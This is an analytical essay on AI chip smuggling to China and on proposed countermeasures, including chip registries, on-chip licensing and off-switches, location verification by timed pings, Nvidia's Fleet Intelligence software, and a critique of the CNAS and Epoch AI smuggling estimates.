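Harithas went through 11 smuggling tactics, from bribing customs officers to small submarines, and rated how likely each was to escape detection. He gave no total but concluded that smuggling was probably more common than people suspected, because smugglers combine tactics. Some of his examples make smuggling look too easy. He calculated that 609 H100s would fit in one small freight box, but Grunewald and Aird expected smugglers to move mostly whole servers, which are far bulkier.

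He proposed letting only approved companies take part in the trade. Distributors, resellers and shippers would have to attend a workshop on the rules, pass a test and take a refresher at least once a year. Every shipment would carry a digital waybill, an electronic document with a unique code that lists the goods and their destination. Customs officers would sign it at each checkpoint. The buyer would have to name an approved shipper at the time of sale or lose the order. Shippers would tell BIS each month about any consignment that had not arrived within two to four weeks. Small regional teams, each with two to four American specialists and local customs officers, would help with suspicious cases.

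Harithas considered a chip registry but rejected it, because he thought that its supporters had mostly not explained how it would work in practice and that it raised privacy problems. He cited Intel, which put a serial number in each Pentium III processor in 1999 and had to retreat after a public outcry. But the CNAS paper had described the logistics of a registry in some detail six months earlier. The comparison with Intel is also weak, because people had Pentium IIIs in their home computers, while companies own almost all controlled AI chips.

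The more important difference is that a waybill follows a shipment only until it arrives, whereas a registry with inspections covers the chip for as long as someone owns it. The servers in the $120 million Malaysian order left for China only after delivery, so the shipper would have had nothing to report. Certification might have made it harder for the broker to get the servers. Random inspections at the CNAS rate would have had roughly a 40 percent chance of finding one of the 2,400 missing chips within six months, assuming a million chips were registered.

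### What the reporting of 2024 overturned

By mid-2024 journalists were describing larger orders. Besides the order for 2,400 H100s, Grunewald and Fist cite one worth $103 million. They also calculate that smugglers' likely profits from three reported cases were more than double BIS's yearly budget for enforcing export controls.

These reports conflicted with the forecast's timing. Grunewald and Aird had not expected large-scale smuggling until Nvidia released its next generation of chips, because the A800 and H800 were still legal and nearly as good. They wrote that there would be almost no smuggling if enough of those chips were available. Less than two weeks after their report came out, BIS announced that it would control both chips.

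Large orders also didn't need the backing that Grunewald and Aird had imagined. The buyer in the Malaysian case was an appliance company working through a private broker, and nothing in the account suggests that the Chinese state was involved. Grunewald and Aird had assumed that a shell company would buy about 100 chips a year, and that anyone wanting thousands would have to run a real cloud business. The Malaysian shell company ordered 2,400 without running one, which was more than their central estimate for the entire shell-company scheme in a year.

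Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later judged that the 2024 reporting had borne out CNAS's expectation of larger-scale smuggling. But the IAPS report's central estimate for 2025 was probably far too low. In 2025, Grunewald and Fist put the median for 2024 at 140,000 chips, about 25 times that estimate, though still within the report's very wide range.

Court cases have since weakened another of Grunewald and Aird's assumptions, that smugglers were unlikely to buy through front companies in the United States, where Nvidia and BIS could check them more easily. The alleged front company in the Florida case was in Tampa, and Lenovo thought Hsu's order was a domestic sale. Fortune describes an allegation that in March 2024 Matthew Kelly, a New York marketing executive, drafted a pitch seeking partners to help move Nvidia chips to China and called the business "lucrative". Grunewald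 and Aird had recognized that their main proposal, a registry of exported chips, would not list chips that smugglers bought inside the United States, and they were unsure whether BIS had the legal power to make sellers report domestic sales too.

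## The 2024 proposals for security mechanisms on chips, and how they have held up

In October 2023 Fist and Grunewald proposed random inspections, which would show a chip's location only on the day it was inspected. In January 2024 *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Fist, Onni Aarne and Caleb Withers, suggested using the chip itself for some of this checking. The report introduced the term "on-chip governance" for security features, in a chip or its associated hardware, that enforce or verify rules about the chip's use.

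The 2024 proposals started from a criticism of export controls. The controls have to cover many buyers to work, which costs American chip makers sales, irritates partner countries and gives foreign firms a reason to build without American parts. Smugglers still get chips through. If a chip could show where it was, or stop working for unauthorized users, BIS could aim its rules at particular users and allow more trade.

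### What the chip needs

A data-centre chip runs firmware, low-level software from its maker that controls the hardware before any customer's program starts. An owner who could replace the firmware could remove any rule written into it. Secure boot prevents this. When the chip powers up, a small program that nobody can alter after manufacture checks the maker's digital signature on the firmware, and the chip loads the firmware only if the signature is valid. Apple uses similar features to keep unauthorised apps off the iPhone.

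Each chip also needs a device key, a unique secret number that the maker puts into it. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without learning the secret. A regulator can then tell which individual chip sent a message.

Remote attestation combines the two. A verifier sends the chip a new random number. The chip computes a short digest of the firmware it is running, signs the digest together with the random number, and sends both back. The verifier compares the digest with the one for approved firmware. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't record a good answer and replay it later. Google uses this kind of check on chips in its own data centres.

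Protected firmware updates let a regulator or maker change the rules after a sale. The chip accepts only updates that the maker has signed. Aarne, Fist and Withers sketched a design in which a hardened security module would also stop the chip from operating until its firmware was up to date, so an owner couldn't keep using an old version with a known flaw.

Much of the proposed technology already exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, reports that Nvidia's H100 has secure boot, remote attestation and keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture. But Nvidia built these features for commercial security, such as protecting customers who share a cloud company's machines. Export enforcement is much harder, because the mechanisms have to work even when the machine's owner tries to defeat them.

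### Checking a claim without seeing the data

The January 2024 report made privacy a main part of its case and rejected secret monitoring and back doors. Under its proposal, the user of a chip would make a claim, such as how much computation a training run took or which data set it used, and the chip would supply evidence for that claim alone. The evidence would come from a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or change. A regulator could therefore rely on the answer without seeing the developer's code or data. The mechanisms would mainly go on data-centre chips, not on home computers.

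This part of the proposal has made little progress. Ansari notes that the sealed environment on current AI chips does not yet cover work spread over several chips, and developers train leading models on hundreds or thousands. The report's main American example of a use for on-chip verification also no longer applies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report large training runs, and verification could have backed up those reports, but the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

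### Licences that expire

Verification only produces information, so Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed enforcing rules with an operating licence, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. The chip stops working without a current licence. BIS could have the licence withheld if it learned that the owner had obtained the chip illegally, or if the owner refused a legally required check.

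*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) later gave the most detailed public design. The design puts thousands of small "security blocks" on each chip, each controlling a simple operation that the chip can't do without. A block generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to the licence issuer, who signs it and sends it back. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance, which falls by one with each operation. The block stops working when the allowance reaches zero.

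This arrangement shuts a chip down by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that a smuggler has hidden and disconnected from the internet. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

Ansari describes a RAND proposal under which an unlicensed chip would slow to 1 percent of its normal performance rather than shut off. Intel already sells a similar scheme, which unlocks processor features when the customer pays for them. Even so, in April 2026 Ansari rated hardware off-switches as still needing research and development, the survey's grade for ideas that look technically plausible but have no working prototype.

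### How strong the lock must be, and how long it takes

Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguished three settings, which they called minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. In their plan, the protection a chip needs depends on the setting. Where inspectors can visit occasionally, it may be enough to make chips tamper-evident, so that any attempt to interfere leaves a permanent mark. If the owner doesn't care whether anyone sees the mark, the chip has to physically resist interference.

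Smuggled chips in China belong in the last group. BIS can do little investigating there, so a licence meant to disable those chips would need the strongest protection, which is also the least developed. A cloud company in Malaysia that wants to keep buying from Nvidia has much more to lose from a failed inspection. The mechanisms would therefore be most reliable with buyers against whom BIS can still enforce the rules.

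The report proposed introducing the mechanisms in stages. In the short term, firmware updates could add an early form of licence to exported chips, as an extra precaution for sales to risky destinations. Tamper-evident hardware would follow, and later generations of chips would approach full tamper-proofing. The report estimated that leading firms could produce adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of work. According to Ansari, it allowed another four years for the new chips to become widespread enough.

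Counted from January 2024, those figures put a finished design between mid-2025 and early 2028, and wide use between mid-2029 and early 2032. The mid-2025 date has passed, but the estimate assumed serious effort from chip firms, so this isn't quite a failed forecast. Even so, the full system could not help with the smuggling of the mid-2020s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a possible shortcut, a separate secure processor that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with an ordinary AI chip. It estimates that development would take perhaps one to two years, and that mass production and fitting the device to existing chips would take another year.

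### Market access as payment

The report's first recommendation was an executive order creating an interagency working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The group would work to get on-chip mechanisms into every export-controlled data-centre chip. The Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments, the National Science Foundation and the intelligence agencies would provide staff and expertise, and a technical panel from industry and universities would advise the group.

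Chip companies would still have to do most of the engineering, and the report proposed that the Commerce Department reward them with "advance export market commitments". These are modelled on advance market commitments, binding contracts in which a government guarantees a market for a product, such as a vaccine, before anyone has developed it. Here the reward would be permission to export. If a company added a specified set of security features, Commerce might promise not to extend export controls to new countries, or might relax its policy of refusing licences for exports to lower-risk customers in China.

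This would cost the Treasury nothing, and lost sales give chip makers a strong motive to accept. The weakness is that a company would spend years on the hardware and have to trust a later administration to honour the deal. The government's reversal over Nvidia's H20 in 2025 offered little reassurance, even though it went in Nvidia's favour.

Under the remaining recommendations, NIST would fund work that could be done outside the chip companies, such as work on tamper-proof enclosures. The Commerce Department would grant export licences according to a device's security features, starting with easier destinations. The government's cybersecurity agency would pay outsiders to find flaws, perhaps beginning with a public prize for breaking the security features on existing chips. The State and Commerce departments would try to agree common standards with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and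 Japan, which are important to the supply chain.

### What changed by December 2024

Eleven months later, Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri published a shorter paper for policymakers, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). They presented it as a summary of the earlier work plus recommendations, but its emphasis was different. They now used the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" and described three separate devices instead of one security module that could serve many policies.

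The first mechanism is location verification, the only one the paper says the government could adopt immediately. The second, "bandwidth bottlenecking", would let a chip exchange data at high speed with only a limited number of others, so that a buyer couldn't wire enough of them together to train a leading model. The third is a licence that the chip uses up as it calculates. For higher-stakes uses, the paper calls for more research first and warns that a rushed design could force a choice between security and usability.

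The three main recommendations do not include the executive order. The authors instead asked for research funding through existing bodies, including NIST, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Semiconductor Technology Center. They also proposed that NIST develop security standards with industry.

The offer to chip makers shrank as well. The January report had suggested easier sales to some customers in China. The December proposal was only to exempt exported hardware with the right features from new restrictions. That was probably easier to defend in Washington, where both parties were competing to look tough on China.

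The narrowing has held up well, mostly because the other two devices have not. Limits on bandwidth depend on the idea that training needs very fast links between chips. One version, from a BIS request for comment, would have capped traffic outside an approved group of chips at 1 gigabyte a second, while an A100 can exchange 600. But developers are learning to train over slow connections. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by current standards, so a cap would still hinder a leading lab, but less than it would have in 2024.

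### Finding a chip by timing its replies

The location method that CNAS and most later writers prefer comes from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 IAPS paper by Asher Brass and Aarne. A server at a known place, often called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the time taken sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

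*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) writes the rule as

r = ½ρκc,

where r is the greatest possible distance, ρ the round-trip time, c the speed of light, and κ the fraction of that speed at which the signal travels. In glass fibre κ is about two thirds, which gives roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. A reply that takes 10 milliseconds has spent at most 5 on the way back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Every extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the radius, whatever caused it, including the time the chip takes to compute its signature.

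Suppose a company in Malaysia has bought some chips and the landmark is in Singapore. The table gives the shortest physically possible reply time from several places. The last column is for a signal travelling at the full speed of light, which signals nearly reach through air or between satellites.

| Place | Distance from Singapore | Fastest reply through fibre | Fastest reply at light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
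| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 3 ms | 2 ms |
| Bangkok | 1,420 km | 14 ms | 9 ms |
| Southern Hainan, China | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |

A server in Singapore can't get a reply through fibre from a chip in Shenzhen in less than 26 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in 8 milliseconds, the chip isn't in Shenzhen or Hainan. A chip in Kuala Lumpur will take longer than the theoretical minimum of 3 milliseconds, because real cables bend and network equipment adds delay, but its reply could be delayed much further before it was slow enough to have come from China.

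A cautious regulator would use the last column, in case a smuggler built a link faster than fibre. Ansari treats such equipment as a theoretical worry. The stricter rule still leaves a margin for Kuala Lumpur, but it fails for Bangkok, where even a perfect fibre connection takes 14 milliseconds, which exceeds the 13-millisecond limit for ruling out Hainan. Adding a landmark in Bangkok would solve this. With several landmarks, the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

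A chip's location is harder to verify near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would have to receive a chip's reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to show that the chip is not in China, and the chip's own processing could use up most of that time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also identifies users near borders as needing unusual accuracy.

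Satellite positioning would be much more precise, but GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are fairly easy to fake. BIS also doesn't really need that precision, since it wants to know whether a chip is in China, and customers may prefer to keep the exact location private.

### Why a slow reply proves little

A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is close, because an owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance permits. A slow reply is harder to interpret. One that takes 40 milliseconds could come from a chip in Shenzhen, a chip in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network, a chip whose traffic takes a roundabout route, or a chip whose owner has delayed the reply on purpose. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* concludes that enforcement needs trustworthy landmarks close to where chips are supposed to be, since distant ones can't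 rule out large areas.

An owner can also unplug the chip or keep it off the internet. Location verification can show that a chip that used to respond quickly from Malaysia now responds slowly or not at all, but it can't be used to search China for smuggled chips.

For the $120 million Malaysian order, daily checks would have shown within a day or so that 2,400 chips had stopped responding from nearby. The shell company could have disappeared, but investigators would still have had the broker, the data centre and the seller to investigate, which is a lot more than they usually have.

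### What the method assumes about the keys

Timing alone measures the distance to whatever device sent the reply, so a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer on behalf of chips in Shenzhen. The device key is supposed to prevent this. The landmark sends a new random number that only the right chip can sign. If the Malaysian computer has to pass the number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, its reply will arrive too late to have come from a chip in Malaysia.

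The method assumes that each chip has its own key, that nobody can copy the key out of the chip, and that the firmware won't sign numbers in advance for an unauthorized party. It also needs a list of which key belongs to which chip and where that chip should be, which is why the IAPS paper suggests combining it with a registry. The registry that Fist and Grunewald proposed in 2023 is still needed, even if the chips make some inspections unnecessary.

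*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* proposes another method, for rented chips that don't give the customer access to an attestation key. The method identifies each chip by small physical quirks that serve as a fingerprint, and combines this with the timing test. The paper acknowledges that the guarantees are weaker. It presents the method as a check on hosts that cooperate, and a smuggler would not cooperate.

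### A lock that others could pick

Critics worry that a hacker or a foreign government could take over any feature that gives an outsider power over a chip. This is a serious objection to licences. Petrie lists risks that arise outside the chip. Someone who stole the signing keys could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several countries, requiring several parties to sign each licence, and using different keys for different batches. These measures would help, but a hospital or bank that runs on such chips would depend on an institution that does not exist yet.

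The record of commercial security hardware is also discouraging. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, an earlier kind of sealed environment. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that chip companies rush products to market and skimp on security testing, and that buyers are poorly placed to notice. Aarne and Petrie prefer open-source designs that outside experts can examine.

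Location checks expose much less, because a chip that signs a random number doesn't give anyone a way to read its data or switch it off. Opponents often bring up the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that the National Security Agency designed with a built-in way for officials to read private messages. CNAS uses it as the example of what not to build. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Chip Security Act, replies that Clipper weakened encryption and that location checks don't affect encryption. That seems right as long as the mechanism only checks location.

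If a location check can detect only that a chip has failed to respond, the obvious next step is to make unresponsive chips shut down, which Brass and Aarne discuss as "region locking". A missed check would then disable the chip instead of only raising a warning, which would bring back every risk of the licence.

### Whether foreign buyers would accept it

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had questioned Nvidia about the security of its processors while Congress was considering tracking requirements. Nvidia said publicly that its chips had no kill switches or back doors and explained why it thought both were bad ideas. Timing checks require neither, but worried customers may not care. If buyers decide that American chips send information to the US government, Huawei or another Chinese supplier gains,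 even if its products are worse.

Aarne, Fist and Withers would say that blanket controls drive buyers away too, and that a customer who can't get a chip at all is worse off than one whose chip has to respond to a ping. This is a good reply for countries that would otherwise face a ban, but buyers in countries that can already import freely get a new obligation and nothing in return.

Open designs could ease some of the suspicion, but Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a very suspicious government might still reject them for fear of a flaw too subtle to spot. They mention long-standing speculation that the NSA weakened two American encryption standards. They consider having rival blocs each supply one of two security processors, so that neither bloc could misuse its own. That might be worth the trouble for a treaty between great powers, but it is far too elaborate for a sale of servers to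 a Malaysian cloud company.

### An owner with time and tools

The January report acknowledged that commercial security features are not built to stop a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. Later papers have not changed that judgment, but they define the goal more clearly. Ansari argues for the standard that nuclear inspectors use, which is to make cheating likely to leave traces rather than to make it impossible.

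Petrie's design tries to make attacking chips in bulk laborious. It scatters thousands of security blocks across each chip, so an attacker has to disable each one separately without damaging the circuits around it, instead of unlocking the whole chip by breaking one central lock. Separate keys for each chip would do the same for location checks, because a smuggler with 2,400 chips would have to repeat the work 2,400 times. The technical papers don't include an estimate of how much work that is for a current Nvidia chip, which would settle whether bulk attacks are practical.

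### Cost, and chips already in use

Estimates of the cost of location checks vary more than supporters tend to admit. Ansari reports Brass and Aarne's figure of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen landmarks. Transformer gives a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At that price, three dozen servers would cost $900,000 a year, so the two estimates must rest on different assumptions. A demonstration of the method on H100s used servers rented from Google's cloud, which may be cheaper than building new ones.

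Even the highest figure is about what Fist and Grunewald expected random inspections to cost each year, and a tenth of the value of the one Malaysian order. None of these figures seems to include the cost of the investigators, already in short supply at BIS, who would have to follow up when a chip stopped responding.

Off-switches and tamper-proof enclosures would cost much more. Aarne and Petrie use 5 to 10 percent of the hardware's price as an illustration, which is $2,500 to $5,000 on a $50,000 chip. Honest buyers would also pay this added cost.

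Chips already in data centres cannot be redesigned, but a firmware update might add security mechanisms to them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also suggests this approach, since recent chips already contain the necessary keys. The Chip Security Act would give companies 180 days to comply. Opponents say that major changes to a chip take two to three years, while IAPS says that an update could take as little as six months. The estimates differ partly because updating existing features does not require a new chip.

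An update has no effect on a chip whose owner refuses to install it, and smugglers' customers will refuse. The method can't help with chips that reached China before the checks began. It could help only with chips that lawful owners still hold and might later resell.

### CSET's comparison of five methods

The fullest assessment so far is a 2026 CSET report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Feldgoise explained the report to Tavenner in the interview *Should We Track AI Chips?*, which CSET published in October 2026. The team compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and three kinds of geolocation: satellite positioning, inference from the networks a chip connects to, and timed pings.

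Only physical inspections and timed pings were judged to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

That result counts against the mail-in inspections that Fist and Grunewald proposed in 2023, which CSET considers not secure enough. The result is much more favourable to the 2024 shift towards location verification.

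The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that had passed. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. The result is therefore fairly robust to the choice of numbers, though it still depends on how the team modelled smugglers' responses. The team recommended that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the four tests, with physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious cases.

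Feldgoise said that pings have "serious limitations", that they would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, and that nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost would deter. Open Philanthropy has funded CSET heavily, so this view isn't independent of the funder, but it comes from a different team that used its own framework and marked down one of CNAS's ideas. Ansari's survey is a weaker check on this point than it appears, because it rates timed pings as achievable in the near term largely on the basis of Brass and Aarne's paper, and Aarne also co-wrote the January 2024 report.

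Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a problem that better timing can't solve. A chip in Singapore may be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location is the same in both cases. A Chinese developer that can rent chips abroad has less need to smuggle them, and stopping such rentals requires rules about customers.

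### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. Later that year the company introduced software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that can report where its chips are. Nvidia presented it as a tool for running large data centres, with readings on power use and temperature. Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* that the software was of limited use for enforcement because customers could choose whether to install it.

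On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. It said the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and that Nvidia would keep checking customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, described the wider package as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Huang was due before Congress the next day.

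A small program on the server sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, the system uses these readings and communication delays to check whether a chip is where it should be. On newer chips, Nvidia's attestation service also verifies cryptographically that the chip is genuine and its configuration is unaltered. These are recognisably the parts that the 2024 reports described, and they run on ordinary commercial hardware.

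These differences matter for smuggling. Nvidia offers attestation in Fleet Intelligence for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not for older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200. For Hopper chips, the evidence seems to depend more on what the owner's server reports. The hardware is probably not the obstacle, since the H100 has the necessary keys and the public demonstration of timed pings used H100s.

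The software covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone. The new rule will raise the number covered, but it applies to a type of customer, and the Malaysian shell company was not clearly of that type. Hsu bought from Lenovo inside the United States, where the requirement doesn't apply.

The rule fits Grunewald and Aird's cloud-company scheme much better, because a real cloud company needs to stay on good terms with Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that Nvidia makes cloud providers there join a monitoring programme before they can become official partners. A provider whose chips stopped reporting would risk its next delivery, which Nvidia can withhold without an off-switch on any chip.

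## The June 2025 smuggling estimate and its six recommendations

In a working paper that CNAS published on 11 June 2025, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. In October 2023 they had given even odds that a concerted effort would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024, so their new median was about eleven times the old one.

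Grunewald and Fist had to work from indirect evidence because nobody had counted the smuggled chips. Exporters had little legal reason to find out where their chips went, and BIS had few people to check. Researchers who traced American chips to the Russian army could examine weapons that Ukrainian soldiers had collected, but nobody collects such evidence for researchers inside China.

### Precedent, demand, press reports and online listings

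The paper begins with evidence that Chinese traders have long evaded American export controls and have rarely been penalized. Nikkei Asia's analysis of customs data found that more than $570 million of American chips went from China to Russia in 2022, up from $51 million the year before. This precedent makes AI chip smuggling plausible, but it doesn't help estimate how many AI chips were smuggled.

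Chinese developers also had good reason to want the banned chips. Grunewald and Fist calculated that the best banned chip was about seven times as fast for training as the best chip Nvidia could legally sell in China, and two to three times as fast as the best Chinese one. Among notable models built entirely in China by 2025, 22 have known training hardware, and only two of those were trained on Chinese chips. Some developers had bought their American chips legally, as DeepSeek did, so the count is stronger evidence of a preference for American chips than of smuggling.

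The press reports are stronger evidence. Besides the $120 million Malaysian order and another worth $103 million, Grunewald and Fist cite the arrest of three people in Singapore in a case involving $390 million of servers. The founder of a Chinese start-up guessed in 2024 that there were more than 100,000 H100s in China. Nvidia launched the H100 after the controls began, so almost any H100 in China got there in violation of them.

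Falling premiums also suggest that supply had grown. In 2023 vendors were asking nearly double the usual price for an A100. In the later reports that Grunewald and Fist collected, the median price was about 1.3 times the manufacturer's, with delivery in weeks.

Finally, they searched for H100s and H200s on the Chinese shopping platforms JD.com and Taobao and on Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum that people use as an informal market. They checked each result by hand and found 132 listings, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Some sellers on Baidu Tieba stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. From these figures, Grunewald and Fist inferred a total stock of around 100,000 chips in December 2024.

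The total seems to come from applying those two averages to every listing, since 57 × 1,200 plus 75 × 400 is 98,400. That is a large extrapolation, because sellers who advertise their stock may have more of it than others, and two brokers may be offering the same chips. Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that some listings are probably fake or for counterfeit goods, and that the largest deals would never appear on a public website. Stock on one date is also different from a year's sales. They rightly treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

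The paper's argument about Singapore is also weaker than it looks. Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue, and Grunewald and Fist thought it unlikely that the region could use so many chips. But they note in an endnote Nvidia's explanation that customers used Singapore for billing and that shipments there were under 2 percent of revenue. If so, the 18 percent is weak evidence of where the chips went.

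### Rebuilding the model

Grunewald and Fist made their smuggling estimate with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each unknown from a range the researchers chose, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution, and its median is the value that half of the runs exceed.

The model has two smuggling routes, shell companies and real cloud companies, which are much like the schemes in the 2023 forecast. The estimate for the shell company route now starts from the vendors in China who resell the chips.

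The ranges in the table are from the paper, but the midpoints and yearly totals are reconstructions that do not appear in it. The midpoints are geometric (the square root of low times high), which suits ranges whose high end is many times the low end.

| Input | Low | Midpoint | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors in China | 38 | 75 | 150 |
| Chips per vendor per month | 17 | 130 | 1,000 |
| **Route one, chips per year** | 7,800 | 118,000 | 1,800,000 |
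| Front cloud companies | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Chips per company per year | 10,000 | 32,000 | 100,000 |
| Share sent to China | 40% | 63% | 99% |
| **Route two, chips per year** | 4,000 | 63,000 | 990,000 |

There is some evidence for the number of vendors. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers advertising controlled chips online, and a search by Grunewald and Fist found a similar number. They assumed the true number could be anywhere from half to double that. The Journal's reporters could verify only 25 of the 70, so even the low end of the range is above the confirmed count.

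The inputs for route two are closer to guesses. Grunewald and Fist counted about ten mid-sized cloud providers in each of Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, and assumed that at most a quarter were fronts. Their count leaves out Malaysia, where the best-described case took place. They capped orders at 100,000 chips a year because larger ones attract press coverage. A front would also have to keep some chips running, or its low power use and lack of customers would look suspicious.

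They gave a 75 percent chance that smugglers used only route one on a large scale in 2024, a 20 percent chance that they used both routes, and a 5 percent chance that the whole framework is wrong. At the midpoints, route one gives 118,000 chips and the two routes together give 181,000. The average of those figures, weighted 75 to 20, is about 131,000, which is close enough to the published median to suggest that the reconstruction is roughly right.

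### Where the 140,000 comes from

The result depends mostly on how many chips each vendor sells. Grunewald and Fist calculate from news reports that the average vendor sells about 200 controlled chips a year. At that rate, 75 vendors would sell 15,000 chips a year, about a ninth of the published median.

The press average of 200 a year is about 17 a month, which is the bottom of the model's range, so every other draw is higher.

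There were reasons to assume a high average per vendor. Journalists had reported single transactions of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and some vendors described monthly orders in the hundreds. A few very large sellers can raise the average far above what a typical vendor sells, and the largest have the most reason to avoid reporters. But if 65 of the 75 vendors sold 200 chips each, the other ten would have to sell about 10,500 each to reach 118,000, or more than four times the Malaysian order. Nobody had reported ten such sellers in 2024, so the median depends on sellers that the press had not found.

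The model may also count some chips twice in the scenario where smugglers use both routes. Route one counts chips when vendors sell them in China, and route two counts them when cloud companies send them there, so the model counts a front company's chips twice if they end up with the same vendors. The effect on the median is probably small because that scenario has a weight of only 20 percent.

Grunewald and Fist acknowledge another upward bias. They focused on how large-scale smuggling could succeed, so the two routes probably understate the difficulties. They describe the result as an extrapolation from known cases that may help policymakers set priorities in the absence of better data.

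### How sure they were of 100,000

The paper's wording about the 100,000-chip figure varies. Early on, Grunewald and Fist write that the evidence "strongly suggests that at least 100,000 AI chips were smuggled". A few pages later, and again in the appendix, they say only that the total more likely than not exceeded 100,000. The conclusion refers to tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips.

The weaker versions fit the model better. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the model's 90 percent interval runs from 17,000 to 772,000 chips. If the distribution is roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40 percent chance that the true number was below 100,000. That chance is too high to justify "strongly suggests." CNAS was more careful in its press release, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), which gave the full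 range along with the median.

Grunewald and Fist also estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 percent of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent, and between 1 and 30 percent of the computing power for inference (running finished models), with a median of 6 percent. The rest came from Huawei's Ascend chips and about a million H20s that Nvidia sold legally. The inference share is lower because the H20 is unusually good at running finished models. Grunewald and Fist assumed that it reaches 80 percent of its theoretical speed in inference, against 12 percent for an H100.

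These shares are even less certain than the chip count, because they add guesses about Huawei's production. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and the location-checking vendor GeoComply, misstates them. It attributes to CNAS an estimate that up to 30 percent of China's AI inference and up to 40 percent of its training capability depend on smuggled chips. That gives only the top of each range and treats a share of one year's acquisitions as a share of China's total capability.

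### Later estimates

In April 2026 Epoch AI published a fuller model of chip smuggling in 2024 and 2025. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total at each of those points and combined the results.

For the buyers' end, Epoch AI reused CNAS's range for the number of vendors in 2024 and largely kept its range for sales per vendor. CNAS had drawn one average sales figure for all vendors in each run, so every vendor was huge in some runs and tiny in others. Epoch AI thought this made the spread unrealistically wide, so it let vendors differ from one another while still sharing good and bad years.

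At the other end, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, discounted the total for allegations that might be false, and scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. The last step matters most, because if investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is four times the known one, but if they detect 80 percent, it is only a quarter larger. Epoch AI assumed a median detection rate of 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

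*ChinaTalk*, a newsletter on Chinese technology, made a third estimate. The table compares the medians as Epoch AI reports them, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| Chips smuggled | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
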